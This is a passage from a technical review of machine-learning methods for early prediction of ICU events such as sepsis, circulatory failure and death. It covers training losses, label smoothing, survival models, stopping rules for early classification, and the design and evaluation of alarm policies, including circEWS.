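3. Train the real network on one group at a time, moving on when its confidence stops improving. The network's confidence depends partly on how much its answers vary when random parts of it are switched off.
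4. Carry examples with a high learned weight, intended to be the hard ones, into the next group for review.

Sun and colleagues report better accuracy than every baseline at every time point on four datasets. They also argue that the order of training affects the result, but with restricted updates it made almost no difference. Training by time gave AUROCs of 0.735 with 20% of the sepsis record and 0.872 with all of it, while training by similarity between stages gave 0.734 and 0.870.

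### Cross-entropy on hourly labels

Training can also take place in a single stage. The network reads each stay in order and outputs a risk score every hour. The loss sums the errors over all hours of all patients, so the parameters are fitted to early and late hours together. Hourly labels also make the task more reasonable, because at hour 2 the network no longer has to detect signs of patient A's sepsis more than 40 hours ahead.

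The standard loss for such labels is *cross-entropy*:

loss = −Σₜ [*y*(*t*) log *ŷ*(*t*) + (1 − *y*(*t*)) log(1 − *ŷ*(*t*))]

where *y*(*t*) is the hourly label and *ŷ*(*t*) the risk score. A score of 0.1 costs 0.11 if the label is 0 and 2.30 if it is 1. On average the loss is lowest when each score equals the true probability, so cross-entropy favours calibrated scores.

Positive time points are rare, so many researchers give them extra weight to keep training from neglecting them. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2023) tested this weighting on two tasks: predicting circulatory failure within 12 hours in HiRID, where 4.3% of time points were positive, and death within 24 hours in MIMIC-III, where 2.1% were. Every weighting they tried lowered AUPRC compared with plain cross-entropy. They attribute the drop to extra false positives. Focal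 loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies well, did no better, probably because it concentrates training on ambiguous time points that no model can classify reliably.

Other results seem to contradict this. Sadanandan found it essential to give positive hours three times the weight of negative ones, but compared this with giving them a third of the weight, so the result doesn't show that extra weight is better than equal weight. *DT-ICU* (2026) reports a larger effect on MIMIC-IV. Without balancing, the model reached 93% accuracy but identified none of the positive cases, and its AUPRC was 0.19. With the labels balanced in training, it identified 91% of positive cases and its AUPRC rose to 0.80. The reported precision and recall imply that about 7% of test cases were positive both before and after, so the improvement did not come from an easier test set.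 AUROC also rose, from 0.75 to 0.98. Reweighting alone would not normally improve the ranking of patients that much, so the unbalanced model had probably failed to train properly.

*MATA-Former & SIICU* (2026) agrees with Yèche and colleagues. It trains its model on labels between 0 and 1 without class weights, on the grounds that weighting amplifies noise. It therefore makes sense to include an unweighted model in the comparison, and to check calibration if a weighted model performs best, because the extra weight inflates scores.

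The length of the record can mislead a model too. If patient A's onset is at hour 48, A supplies no training hours after that, while patient B supplies hours until 72. Late hours therefore come mostly from patients who stay well, and a model can learn that a long record means low risk. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) counters this by sampling one time point per stay, so that time since admission has a similar distribution in patients with and without the event. However, clinicians know how long a patient has been in the ICU, and risk may really fall over that time, so a hospital may want its model to use this information. Matching the times helps test whether the model can also use the patient's physiology. In *DT-ICU*, balancing record lengths as well as labels raised precision from 0.53 to 0.62 but lowered recall from 0.91 to 0.87.

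### Smoothing the labels

An hourly label jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the horizon, though nothing special happens to the patient at that moment. Yèche and colleagues found that models trained with cross-entropy detected the hours just before an event best and those near the edge worst. *Temporal label smoothing* replaces the jump with a gradual rise, so that the certainty demanded of the model falls with distance from the event. For an event *s* hours away, the best-performing version can be written as

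*q*(*s*) = (*e*^(−γ*s*) − *e*^(−γ*H*)) / (1 − *e*^(−γ*H*)), for 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *H*

The label is 0 beyond *H*, which Yèche and colleagues set to twice the prediction horizon. The parameter γ controls how quickly the label falls. Training uses the same cross-entropy formula with *q* in place of *y*.

For patient A, with onset at hour 48, a six-hour horizon and an invented γ of 0.2 per hour, the labels are:

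| Hour | 36 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 45 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothed label | 0 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The training loss now penalizes a high score at hour 41 only slightly more than one at hour 42, and the largest penalty is for missing the event at hour 47. This makes training less sensitive to errors of an hour or two in the recorded onset.

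Smoothing raised AUPRC from 0.391 to 0.406 for circulatory failure and from 0.345 to 0.355 for death. At a threshold where half the positive predictions were correct, the share of circulatory failures that the model flagged at least once in the preceding 12 hours rose more, from 82.8% to 92.5%. Compared with a method that predicts risk over several horizons at once, smoothing cut missed failures from 303 to 152 out of 2,045. The model flagged the additional failures 104 minutes ahead on average. Two methods that estimate when the event will happen came closer to smoothing, each flagging about 89% of failures.

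Most of the improvement was close to the event or far outside the horizon. Near the edge of the horizon, where the labels are smoothest, the model did slightly worse than with cross-entropy. Yèche and colleagues consider errors there less serious because they are the earliest missed warnings and the latest false alarms. That is reasonable if staff can act on short notice, but a hospital that needs the full 12 hours would get slightly worse predictions at the time it needs them.

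Smoothing also changes what the score means. The loss is lowest when the score equals the expected value of *q*, a weighted average of the risks over all horizons up to *H*, so a score of 0.3 no longer means a 30% chance of an event within six hours unless someone recalibrates it. Smoothing also can't make up for a badly defined event. When Yèche and colleagues tried to predict respiratory failure, every method performed close to chance because the labels were ambiguous.

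### Estimating when the event will happen

Two patients can have the same risk of an event in the next three hours while one is in immediate danger and the other is not. A model with a single score per hour can't show the difference. *Dynamic survival analysis* can, because it estimates a separate risk for each future step and updates all of them as data arrive. In their 2024 paper, Yèche and colleagues train the model to estimate the *hazard*, which is the probability that the event begins at step *k* from now if it hasn't begun before then:

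λ(*k* | **X**ₜ) = *P*(*T*ₑ = *t* + *k* | **X**ₜ, *T*ₑ > *t* + *k* − 1)

To remain free of the event for *h* steps, the patient must get through every one of them. The cumulative risk is therefore

*F*(*h* | **X**ₜ) = 1 − (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(*h*))

Two invented patients illustrate the calculation over three one-hour steps:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient C:** hazard | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
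| Chance of no event so far | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.56 × 0.90 = 0.504 |
| Cumulative risk | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.496 |
| **Patient D:** hazard | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of no event so far | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.504 |
| Cumulative risk | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.496 |

A three-hour risk score would be 0.496 for both C and D. Their hazards show that C is three times as likely as D to have the event in the next hour, so an alarm policy that uses hazards can put imminent events first.

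Training applies cross-entropy to every future step:

loss = −Σₜ Σₖ *w*(*t*, *k*) [*y*(*t*, *k*) log λ(*k* | **X**ₜ) + (1 − *y*(*t*, *k*)) log(1 − λ(*k* | **X**ₜ))]

The label *y*(*t*, *k*) is 1 only if the event begins exactly *k* steps after *t*, and the weight *w*(*t*, *k*) is 0 for steps after the event or the end of follow-up.

The survival loss makes the shortage of positive labels much worse. With a six-hour horizon, patient A has a single positive hourly label at hour 42, which the survival loss turns into five zeros and a one. At hour 0, A contributes 47 zeros and a one, and B contributes only zeros. The share of positive labels falls roughly in proportion to the average record length, and the median record has 50 steps in MIMIC-III and 275 in HiRID. The network's initial predictions are also poor. With the usual settings, it starts by predicting a hazard near 0.5 at every step,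 which implies an 88% chance of an event within three steps. In the experiments, training was unstable and sometimes failed completely.

Yèche and colleagues made two repairs. They set the network's starting output for each step to the average frequency of events at that step, using

*b*ₖ = log(*ȳ*ₖ / (1 − *ȳ*ₖ))

where *b*ₖ is the constant added before the output is converted to a probability and *ȳ*ₖ is the average label. If one label in 1,000 is positive, *b*ₖ is −6.9 and the first guess is already 0.001. They also cut off the loss at the prediction horizon. Without the cut-off, the network spends much of its training on events many hours or days away, which are hard to predict and which no alarm will use.

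The AUPRC below counts every time step. Steps are one hour long for death and five minutes long for the other two events.

| Training method | Circulatory failure | Start of ventilation | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.390 | 0.343 | 0.371 |
| With label smoothing | 0.405 | 0.349 | 0.372 |
| Survival, no repairs | 0.374 | 0.215 | did not converge |
| Survival, starting outputs set | 0.392 | 0.313 | 0.362 |
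| Survival, also cut off at the horizon | 0.407 | 0.345 | 0.374 |
| Survival, also with smoothed event times | 0.407 | 0.349 | 0.384 |

Setting the starting outputs makes the survival model trainable, and the cut-off brings its performance level with cross-entropy or slightly above. The version in the last row spreads each event over neighbouring time steps, more widely when the event is further away. It clearly beats label smoothing only for death, by 0.012. At the level of single time steps, the main reason to choose the survival model is therefore the extra information it gives about timing.

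In the earlier results, ordinary label smoothing raised AUPRC for predicting death by 0.010 in a transformer. The table shows a gain of 0.001 in the 2024 experiments, which used a recurrent network. The benefit seems to depend on the network as well as the task.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, tested the same ideas on three experimental fusion devices, where the event is a disruption of the hot plasma. Label smoothing outperformed the deep survival models on all three, and cutting off the survival loss did not consistently help. On one device, the best method was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with ordinary labels. These results may not carry over to ICU patients, but they are a reason not to assume that the repaired survival model will match simpler training everywhere.

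### Deriving risk from forecasts

Some researchers train a model to predict the patient's future measurements and then calculate the risk from the forecast. Clinicians could then see which measurements the model predicts will change. The model also learns from every later measurement, so its training doesn't depend only on rare events.

Nie, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN*, forecast six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for the next six hours from the previous 24. Their model generates many possible futures for each patient. The estimated risk is the share of these futures in which a measurement leaves its safe range or organ function worsens by a set amount. In tests on 6,882 MIMIC-IV patients, the forecasts were among the most accurate of 13 models, but the risk scores derived from them were worse than those of models trained directly on the event:

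| | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity when 5% of time windows trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from forecasts | 0.603 | 0.0174 | 10% |
| Direct recurrent network | 0.650 | 0.0251 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 0.640 | 0.0248 | 20% |

Only 1.04% of windows were positive, so all three AUPRC values are low. The forecasts tended to smooth out sudden changes in blood pressure, and their errors were larger in the 24 hours before an event than in patients without one. A model can do well on average by predicting that most measurements will stay close to their recent values, but an alarm depends on predicting the rare departures. The comparison is limited because the forecasts covered only vital signs and the database's event label was not a verified Sepsis-3 onset.

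Many survival models summarise the patient's condition continuously but check only the final summary against the outcome, so the earlier summaries may have little clinical meaning. *TrajSurv* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trains the summary at each observation to reflect the patient's severity score, such as SOFA, and whether it is rising or falling. On MIMIC-III and eICU, its accuracy was competitive with other deep learning methods. However, it predicts survival from the last observation, so a more meaningful summary at hour 5 does not yet show that a prediction made at hour 5 would be better.

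### Have predictions in the first hours improved?

The evidence is thin. The forecasts by Nie and colleagues require 24 hours of history, so they can't be used on the first day. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can start earlier. It is a single sequence model, trained on MIMIC-IV to predict a patient's measurements and events at any requested future time, and it was used for several outcomes without retraining. For death in the ICU, its AUROC was 0.797 at admission and 0.874 after 24 hours. At admission, however, its Brier score was 0.005 worse than that of a reference based only on how often patients die. After 24 hours it was 0.019 better. The model could therefore rank new arrivals fairly well before it could give useful probabilities. The improvement came from waiting for more data, not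 from using the early data better, and the 24-hour test can't include patients who died or left on the first day.

*NECA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a gain from early data. For each new patient, its method finds past patients whose records looked similar early in the stay. It then calculates what share of them developed organ failure within 6, 12, 24 and 42 hours, and gives these shares to an ordinary prediction model as extra inputs. Average AUROC and AUPRC improved across four types of organ failure and seven prediction models, on both a 2012 PhysioNet collection and 4,000 MIMIC-IV stays. Because the method leaves the underlying model unchanged, it can be combined with any of the training losses above. However, the averages include horizons of up to 42 hours, so predictions for the next six hours may have improved little or not at all.

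## Deciding whether to classify now or wait

A risk score can change every hour, but some decisions that depend on it are hard to reverse. A unit with one free bed gives it to one patient and turns another away. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may have to judge whether a comatose patient will ever wake, and a bad prognosis can lead to the withdrawal of life support. For decisions like these, early classification needs a stopping rule that determines when to commit to an answer instead of collecting more data.

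### Putting a price on waiting

The total-cost formula given earlier uses the patient's true class, which nobody knows during the stay. A stopping rule has to work with an expected cost instead:

expected cost at *t* = *P*(error at *t*) × cost of an error + cost of waiting until *t*

The rule is to stop when no later time is expected to be cheaper. In this invented example, an error costs 10 units:

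| | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 18 | Hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Expected cost of error | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total if an hour's delay costs 0.02 | 3.12 | 2.24 | 1.86 | **1.78** |
| Total if an hour's delay costs 0.1 | 3.6 | **3.2** | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Total if an hour's delay costs 0.3 | **4.8** | 5.6 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

If each hour of delay carries a penalty of 0.1, waiting from hour 6 to hour 12 adds 0.6 but reduces the expected loss from errors by 1.0, so it is worthwhile. Waiting another six hours adds another 0.6 but reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, so the best time to decide is hour 12. The best time would be hour 6 if the hourly penalty were 0.3, and hour 24 if it were 0.02.

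The penalty for delay can change while the evidence stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) treats the decision to send a patient to a step-down ward as a stopping problem. A longer stay may improve survival, but each extra day is expensive and, when beds are short, may keep another patient out. The bottom row of the table might describe a full unit, and the 0.02 row might describe a unit with empty beds.

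The table averages over many patients, and a rule based on averages alone would commit at hour 12 for everyone. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, write the decision for a single patient as

*V*ₜ = min{ℓ(*X*ₜ), *c*ₜ + *E*[*V*ₜ₊₁ | data up to *t*]}

where *X*ₜ is the patient's current risk, ℓ(*X*ₜ) the expected cost of the best action available now, and *c*ₜ the cost of waiting for the next result. *V*ₜ is the lowest expected cost from stage *t* onwards. The calculation starts at the last possible stage, where waiting is no longer an option, and works backwards.

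In their ICU example, a missed death carries a penalty of 10 and an unnecessary escalation of care a penalty of 1, so escalating has the lower expected penalty whenever the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Suppose a hypothetical patient has an estimated risk of 8%, and a test with a penalty of 0.1 would raise that estimate to 20% in a third of such patients and lower it to 2% in the rest. (The average stays at 8%, because the current estimate should already include any predictable rise.) Without the test, staff would not escalate, and the expected penalty would be 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. With the test, it would be ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.4, or 0.5 including the test, so it is better to wait. For a patient at 50% whose estimate would move to 40% or 60%, the test isn't worth doing, because staff would escalate either way.

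A more accurate model is therefore not always worth waiting for. In one of Foo and Chang's other examples, on heart disease, imaging and other late tests raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.898. But they lowered the average penalty for wrong decisions by only 0.008, less than the 0.04 penalty for the extra tests. We can learn little about timing from the ICU example, on deaths among 2,359 admissions, because its first stage already averages vital signs over 24 hours and its last stage adds age and sex, which staff know at admission.

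### Thresholds and forecasts of future cost

The simplest stopping rule is to classify a patient as soon as the predicted probability of the most likely class passes a threshold, such as 90%. This can fail badly when the event is rare. In Foo and Chang's ICU cohort, 8.6% of patients died, so a calibrated model with no other information would assign each new patient a 91.4% probability of survival. The rule would then classify everyone as a survivor at admission.

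Renault and colleagues describe a rule that combines the top probability, its lead over the second-highest and the fraction of the series already seen. Calculating that fraction requires knowing when the series will end, which isn't known during an ICU stay. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* instead calibrates a stopping rule to limit how much accuracy is lost compared with waiting for the complete series. The rule can't make predictions accurate if the classifier is poor even on complete records.

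Unlike a threshold, methods in the ECONOMY family take account of what the next few hours are likely to show. The version in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) groups training series by the classifier's confidence at each time and estimates how series tend to move between these groups. It uses these estimates to forecast a new series' expected cost at every remaining time, and it commits only if the current cost is the lowest. Suppose a patient in the earlier example has an error probability of 0.20 at hour 12, and delay costs 0.1 an hour. If similar patients usually had an error probability of 0.05 by hour 18, the expected cost would fall from 3.2 to 2.3, and the method would wait. It would commit at hour 12 if their error probability usually stayed at 0.20.

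Such forecasts depend on the patients in the training data. If a hospital starts running a test at hour 8 instead of hour 18, forecasts based on the old data will overestimate how long the model needs to wait.

### Learning when to halt

A network can also learn the timing by trial and error. Hartvigsen, Sen and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive-Halting Policy Network for Early Classification*, built a model called EARLIEST that works as follows:

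1. A recurrent network summarises the record so far.
2. A second network turns the summary into a probability of halting, and the model draws at random whether to halt or wait.
3. If it halts, a third network predicts the class.
4. During training, a correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. A separate penalty, with weight λ, pushes the model towards halting early.

Users set the balance between speed and accuracy through λ. They have to try several values and see what halting times result, because λ isn't measured in hours or lives.

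One test of EARLIEST used 11,508 patients from MIMIC-III, half of whom died in hospital. EARLIEST was on average 0.96% more accurate than the best alternative that used the same amount of data, and at most 1.91% more accurate, which is a small gain for a considerably more complicated method. The inputs were daily averages of five vital signs over ten days, so the test can't measure how well the method times predictions to the hour. Hartvigsen and colleagues also filled missing values with averages. If they did this for the days after a patient had died or gone home, the filled values could have revealed when the stay ended.

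### Flagging death after cardiac arrest

Shekhar, Elmer and colleagues (2021), in *Benefit-aware Early Prediction of Health Outcomes on Multivariate EEG Time Series*, applied a stopping rule to a prognosis that doctors have to make. They studied 725 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest at one medical centre, of whom 225 (31%) survived. Each patient had 24 to 96 hours of electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers reduced these recordings to 107 measures, then trained their model, BeneFitter, on 507 patients and tested it on 218.

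BeneFitter commits to only one answer, death. A prediction of survival would leave care unchanged, so Shekhar and colleagues assign it neither a cost nor a saving. For a death flag at hour *t* of a stay lasting *L* hours, the benefit is

(*L* − *t*)*s* if the patient died, or (*L* − *t*)*s* − *M* if the patient survived

where *s* is the value of an hour of ICU time and *M* the cost of a wrong flag. A recurrent network estimates this benefit as data arrive, and the system raises the flag as soon as the estimate is positive.

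Under this rule, the threshold for flagging a patient changes over time. If the patient's chance of survival is *p*, the expected benefit of a flag is (*L* − *t*)*s* − *pM*, which is positive when *p* is below (*L* − *t*)*s*/*M*. In the main hourly experiment, the penalty for a wrong flag equals the value of 100 hours of ICU time. The rule would therefore flag a patient whose chance of survival is below 40% with 40 hours left in the stay, but only below 10% with 10 hours left. To predict death, the rule requires the least certainty early in the stay, when there is the least evidence, because a flag then would save the most ICU time.

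The ratio of 100 is probably far too low. Shekhar and colleagues suggest $500,000 for a lawsuit and $4,000 per unit of ICU time, and say they based the ratio on the average daily cost of intensive care. If $4,000 pays for a day, a lawsuit costs as much as 3,000 hours of intensive care, and with 40 hours left the rule should flag only patients whose chance of survival is below 1.3%. In their own tests, the total benefit was already negative at a ratio of 400. The formula also counts a wrong flag only as a legal expense and omits the value of the life the flag might end.

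The hourly results, with a ratio of 100, were:

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Share of record used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeneFitter | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 64% |
| Network trained jointly for speed and accuracy | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Matching of short telltale patterns | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 52% |

BeneFitter was the most accurate, though pattern matching classified patients sooner. The claim that BeneFitter saves up to half the time comes from comparisons with the joint network, which never stopped early on the hourly data at the setting chosen for it.

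The precision and recall that Shekhar and colleagues report for BeneFitter probably describe predictions of survival, although they discuss precision as the reliability of death flags. A precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.83 can occur together only if the class being predicted made up about 35% of the test patients. That is close to the 31% of the full cohort who survived and far from the 69% who died. A recall of 0.68 would then mean that BeneFitter wrongly predicted death for about a third of the survivors, or more than 20 people in the test set. About 85% of its death flags would be correct, which might be good enough for planning bed use but is nowhere near good enough for a decision about life support.

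### Fixing the sensitivity first

Few clinicians could say what a missed case costs relative to an hour of waiting, but many could say what share of cases they are prepared to miss. Qiu, Zhao and Zheng (2024), in *Optimizing Detection Time and Specificity*, therefore fix a minimum sensitivity and then trade earliness against specificity, the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The same group's later method, described by Qiu, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *Primal-Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees*, also fixes the average cost of waiting. It solves

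maximise specificity, subject to sensitivity ≥ β and average waiting cost ≤ γ

The solution is again to compare stopping now with waiting, using one weight on missed cases and another on waiting. Training raises the first weight if the current rule misses too many cases and the second if it takes too long, so the user doesn't have to choose either.

The group tested the 2026 method on glucose sensors worn by older adults with type 1 diabetes, not on ICU patients. The model used up to an hour of readings to predict whether low blood sugar would follow within 30 minutes. With a target sensitivity of 95%, it reached a specificity of about 80% after an average of 42 minutes. A classifier that always decided at a fixed time needed the full hour to do as well.

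Even with high sensitivity, false positives can outnumber true ones. The researchers oversampled the windows that preceded low blood sugar, so about 30% of their examples were positive. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, precision would be about 67% in that sample but about 13% at a prevalence of 3%. The constraints also apply to averages, so the rule can meet its 95% target overall while missing a much larger share of cases in a particular group of patients.

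### How the rules compare under stated costs

Studies of early classification often use different classifiers, datasets and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. Renault and colleagues tested nine stopping methods and three simple baselines with the same underlying classifier. They scored each method by its average combined penalty for errors and delay, and varied the relative weight of the two.

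The first experiment used 77 standard datasets from many fields. Every error carried the same penalty, and the penalty for delay grew linearly. The four best methods were ECONOMY, a similar method called CALIMERA that predicts whether waiting will lower the combined penalty, the rule that combines three signals, and the plain confidence threshold. At seven of the ten weightings, the two crudest baselines (decide at once, or wait until the end) did better than most published methods.

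The second experiment is closer to medicine. A missed event cost 100 times as much as a false positive, the cost of delay rose exponentially, and only 20% of the series were positive. ECONOMY performed best overall, but the three-signal rule matched or beat it when errors mattered much more than delay. The plain threshold fell out of the top group but still did fairly well. Renault and colleagues explain that the cost of delay climbed steeply only after about 60% of the series, and the classifier had usually passed its threshold by then.

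Given these results, a tuned confidence threshold is the natural baseline for any new method. Forecasting future costs is most worthwhile when those costs are unbalanced and delay is heavily penalized. Without calibration, CALIMERA did much worse and the plain threshold slightly worse. The benchmark did not include EARLIEST or BeneFitter, so we can't tell from it whether learning to halt is worth the extra complexity. For the second experiment, Renault and colleagues also selected datasets in which accuracy rises as the series goes on. If accuracy hardly improves with time, the best policy is to classify at once, so a hospital would first have to check whether it improves on its own task.

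### Do the benchmarks resemble a bedside monitor?

In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) doubt that any of these methods would work outside the laboratory. Most benchmark datasets contain short series already cut from longer recordings, trimmed to equal length and lined up. But a monitor produces a continuous stream in which most of the data belong to none of the classes.

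Wu and colleagues use speech to show how early classification can produce false positives. A model that learns to tell "cat" from "dog" after the first sound will also respond to "catalog" and "dogmatic", to words with "cat" in the middle, and to similar but unrelated sounds. Taking the answer back later doesn't help if someone has already acted on it. When Wu and colleagues inserted examples from a popular benchmark of hand movements into long stretches of random data, one leading method produced thousands of false positives for every true positive.

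Another objection is that many benchmark series are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which requires the whole series, including the part the model is not supposed to have seen yet. When Wu and colleagues shifted each test series in the hand-movement data up or down by a small random amount, the accuracy of six algorithms fell from 87–95% to 59–71%. They also point out that many series in benchmark datasets end in uninformative padding, so an "early" answer may just mean that the model ignored the padding.

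Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reply that a good method learns from ambiguous examples and waits when it meets one. If "cat" often turns into "catalog" in the training data, the model won't decide after the first syllable. They also argue that early classification is only as valuable as the time it saves. Wu and colleagues had mocked a method that recognised abnormal heartbeats 0.18 seconds early. Achenchabe and colleagues respond that waiting does almost no harm in that case, so a method that weighs delay against errors would wait. They accept the point about rescaling and recommend removing the affected datasets from benchmarks.

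The reply works for methods with explicit costs if the training data contain the ambiguous cases. The standard benchmarks mostly lack such cases, so good results on them are weak evidence that a method will work on a continuous stream. Renault and colleagues later assembled 34 datasets without the rescaling and found no significant change in the ranking of methods, which suggests that the earlier rankings were not a product of rescaling. However, those series still have a fixed start and end, unlike a continuous stream.

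The criticism applies only partly to intensive care. Wu and colleagues exempt warnings based on the level of a measurement, such as a pressure approaching a limit, and many ICU models rely heavily on levels. An ICU record also has a natural starting point at admission. But a brief fall in blood pressure that corrects itself can look exactly like the first minutes of shock, which is an example of the "catalog" problem. Rescaling each patient's heart rate by its average over the whole stay also gives the model information from the future. Using an average from the training patients avoids this.

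### Which ICU decisions are made only once

Shekhar and colleagues distinguish classes that exist before recording starts, such as the species of an insect whose wingbeat is recorded, from outcomes, such as a patient's survival, which events after the prediction can still change. More data can reveal the insect's species but not change it. Most benchmark data are of the first kind, while most ICU predictions concern outcomes.

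In sepsis prediction, patients A and B may look the same at hour 6 because neither has an infection. A system that committed to "no sepsis" then would stop monitoring A 38 hours before the earlier of the two possible onsets. Its answer would be correct at hour 6 but useless by hour 44. Committing to "sepsis" is less harmful, since staff can examine the patient and find nothing, but the system couldn't give a second warning if an infection developed two days later. A single answer per stay suits circulatory failure even less, because circulatory failure can recur.

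Early classification makes more sense when the action is hard to reverse and waiting causes real harm. Examples include giving away the last bed and sending a patient to a distant specialist centre. Discharge from the ICU is a less clear example because staff can readmit the patient, though readmission needs a free bed and the patient may have deteriorated in the meantime.

Prognosis after cardiac arrest comes closest to the insect example, because much of the brain injury has already happened when the recording starts and later data partly reveal its extent. But a wrong prediction of death can lead to a patient's death, which is far worse than another day of observation in intensive care, so waiting is usually the better choice under the formula. The model's main use may be to identify patients for whom more recording is unlikely to change the prediction.

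For most other ICU events, the model does not have to stop predicting. Achenchabe and colleagues list revocable decisions as an open problem for early classification. Hourly risk scores already allow such revision, but they may trigger many alarms for the same patient.

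## Turning hourly scores into alarms

Staff can't watch every patient's risk score all day. An *alarm policy* is the rule that turns scores into alarms, and changing it can greatly increase or reduce the number of alarms even if the model stays the same.

### From a threshold to a policy

The simplest policy raises an alarm whenever the score reaches a threshold τ. A hospital can set τ to catch a minimum share of events, to keep false alarms below a limit, or to do both if the model is good enough. With a threshold alone, a patient whose risk stays high triggers another alarm at every update. A *silencing period* of length σ limits the repeats:

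alarm at *t* if *F*(*h* | **X**ₜ) ≥ τ and the last alarm was at least σ ago

Silencing follows false alarms as well as correct ones, because nobody can tell them apart until the event happens or the horizon passes.

A *reset* ends the silencing period early. If a patient's circulation fails and recovers within that period, the next failure is a separate event, and staff need a new warning for it.

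The policy can also give priority to imminent events. This requires a model that estimates the risk over every horizon up to *h*, such as the survival models described earlier. Yèche and colleagues multiply each cumulative risk by a weight *q*(*k*) that shrinks as the horizon *k* grows:

alarm at *t* if *q*(*k*) × *F*(*k* | **X**ₜ) > τ for at least one *k* from 1 to *h*

Patients C and D from the earlier example have equal three-hour risks. With invented weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the three horizons, C's highest product of risk and weight is 0.31 and D's is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.30 triggers an alarm only for C. The shortest horizon at which the product passes the threshold also gives staff a rough idea of how soon the event may come. The silencing period still applies.

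### Counting alarms and events

Hourly precision and sensitivity treat each hour as a separate case, but staff respond to alarms and patients suffer events. Three measures reflect this:

alarm precision = alarms followed by an onset within *h* ÷ all alarms

event recall = events with at least one alarm in the *h* hours before onset ÷ all events

lead time = *t*_E − *t*_first

Here *t*_E is the time of onset and *t*_first is the time of the first alarm in the *h* hours before it. Studies usually average the lead time over only the events that the system caught, so missed events don't lower the average.

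The table applies two policies to invented scores for patient A, with onset at hour 44, a six-hour horizon and a threshold of 0.30:

| Hour | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Threshold only | – | false | – | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| With 4-hour silencing | – | false | – | silenced | silenced | correct | silenced | silenced |

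Both policies catch the event. The threshold alone raises six alarms, with a precision of 83% and a lead time of five hours. Silencing removes four alarms, all of them correct, which leaves two alarms with a precision of 50% and a lead time of three hours. The alarm at hour 37 counts as false because it came seven hours before onset, even though it would have sent a nurse to a patient who went on to have the event.

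Precision is hard to compare between studies that use different silencing periods. With an eight-hour horizon and 30 minutes of silence after each alarm, a single event can contribute up to 16 correct alarms, so a few events with long runs of alarms can raise the whole system's precision.

Models that rank hours well don't always produce the best alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Development of continuous warning system for timely prediction of septic shock*, trained many combinations of model and training data and looked for those with an event recall of at least 90% and an alarm precision of at least 20%. Picking the same number of combinations by highest hourly AUPRC would have left out 70% of those that met both targets.

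### circEWS and the alarms it would raise

Much later work follows the design of circEWS, an early warning system for circulatory failure. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, preprint 2019, journal version 2020) first described it. The study used 36,098 admissions in Bern with 45,886 episodes of circulatory failure, defined as raised lactate together with low blood pressure or drugs that support the circulation. Every five minutes, boosted decision trees estimated the risk of failure in the next eight hours. Each alarm silenced further ones for 30 minutes. If the patient's circulation failed and recovered during that time, a reset allowed new alarms after 25 minutes.

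At a threshold that caught 90% of episodes, about 30% of alarms were correct. The system raised one alarm per patient every 16 hours. In a 24-bed unit, that would be 36 alarms a day, about 25 of them false. Hyland and colleagues consider this low compared with other warning systems. They calculate that a doctor on eight-hour shifts who responded to every alarm would check each patient every second shift.

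They also report that circEWS identified 82% of episodes more than two hours ahead, and that the first alarm came 2 hours 32 minutes before failure on average. Few warnings can therefore have come much earlier. Even if every other first alarm had come at the moment of failure, those more than two hours ahead would have averaged only about three hours. The eight-hour horizon is a poor guide to how much notice staff would usually get.

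Performance also varied between patients. Recall was above 95% for failures in the first eight hours after admission, but about 83% after the first day. Recall was 77% in neurological patients, and in neurosurgical patients only 8% of alarms were correct. Doctors often aim for high blood pressure in these patients to protect blood flow to the brain, and lactate can rise because of the brain injury or the surgery. They can therefore meet the definition of circulatory failure without being in shock, which explains part of the poor performance.

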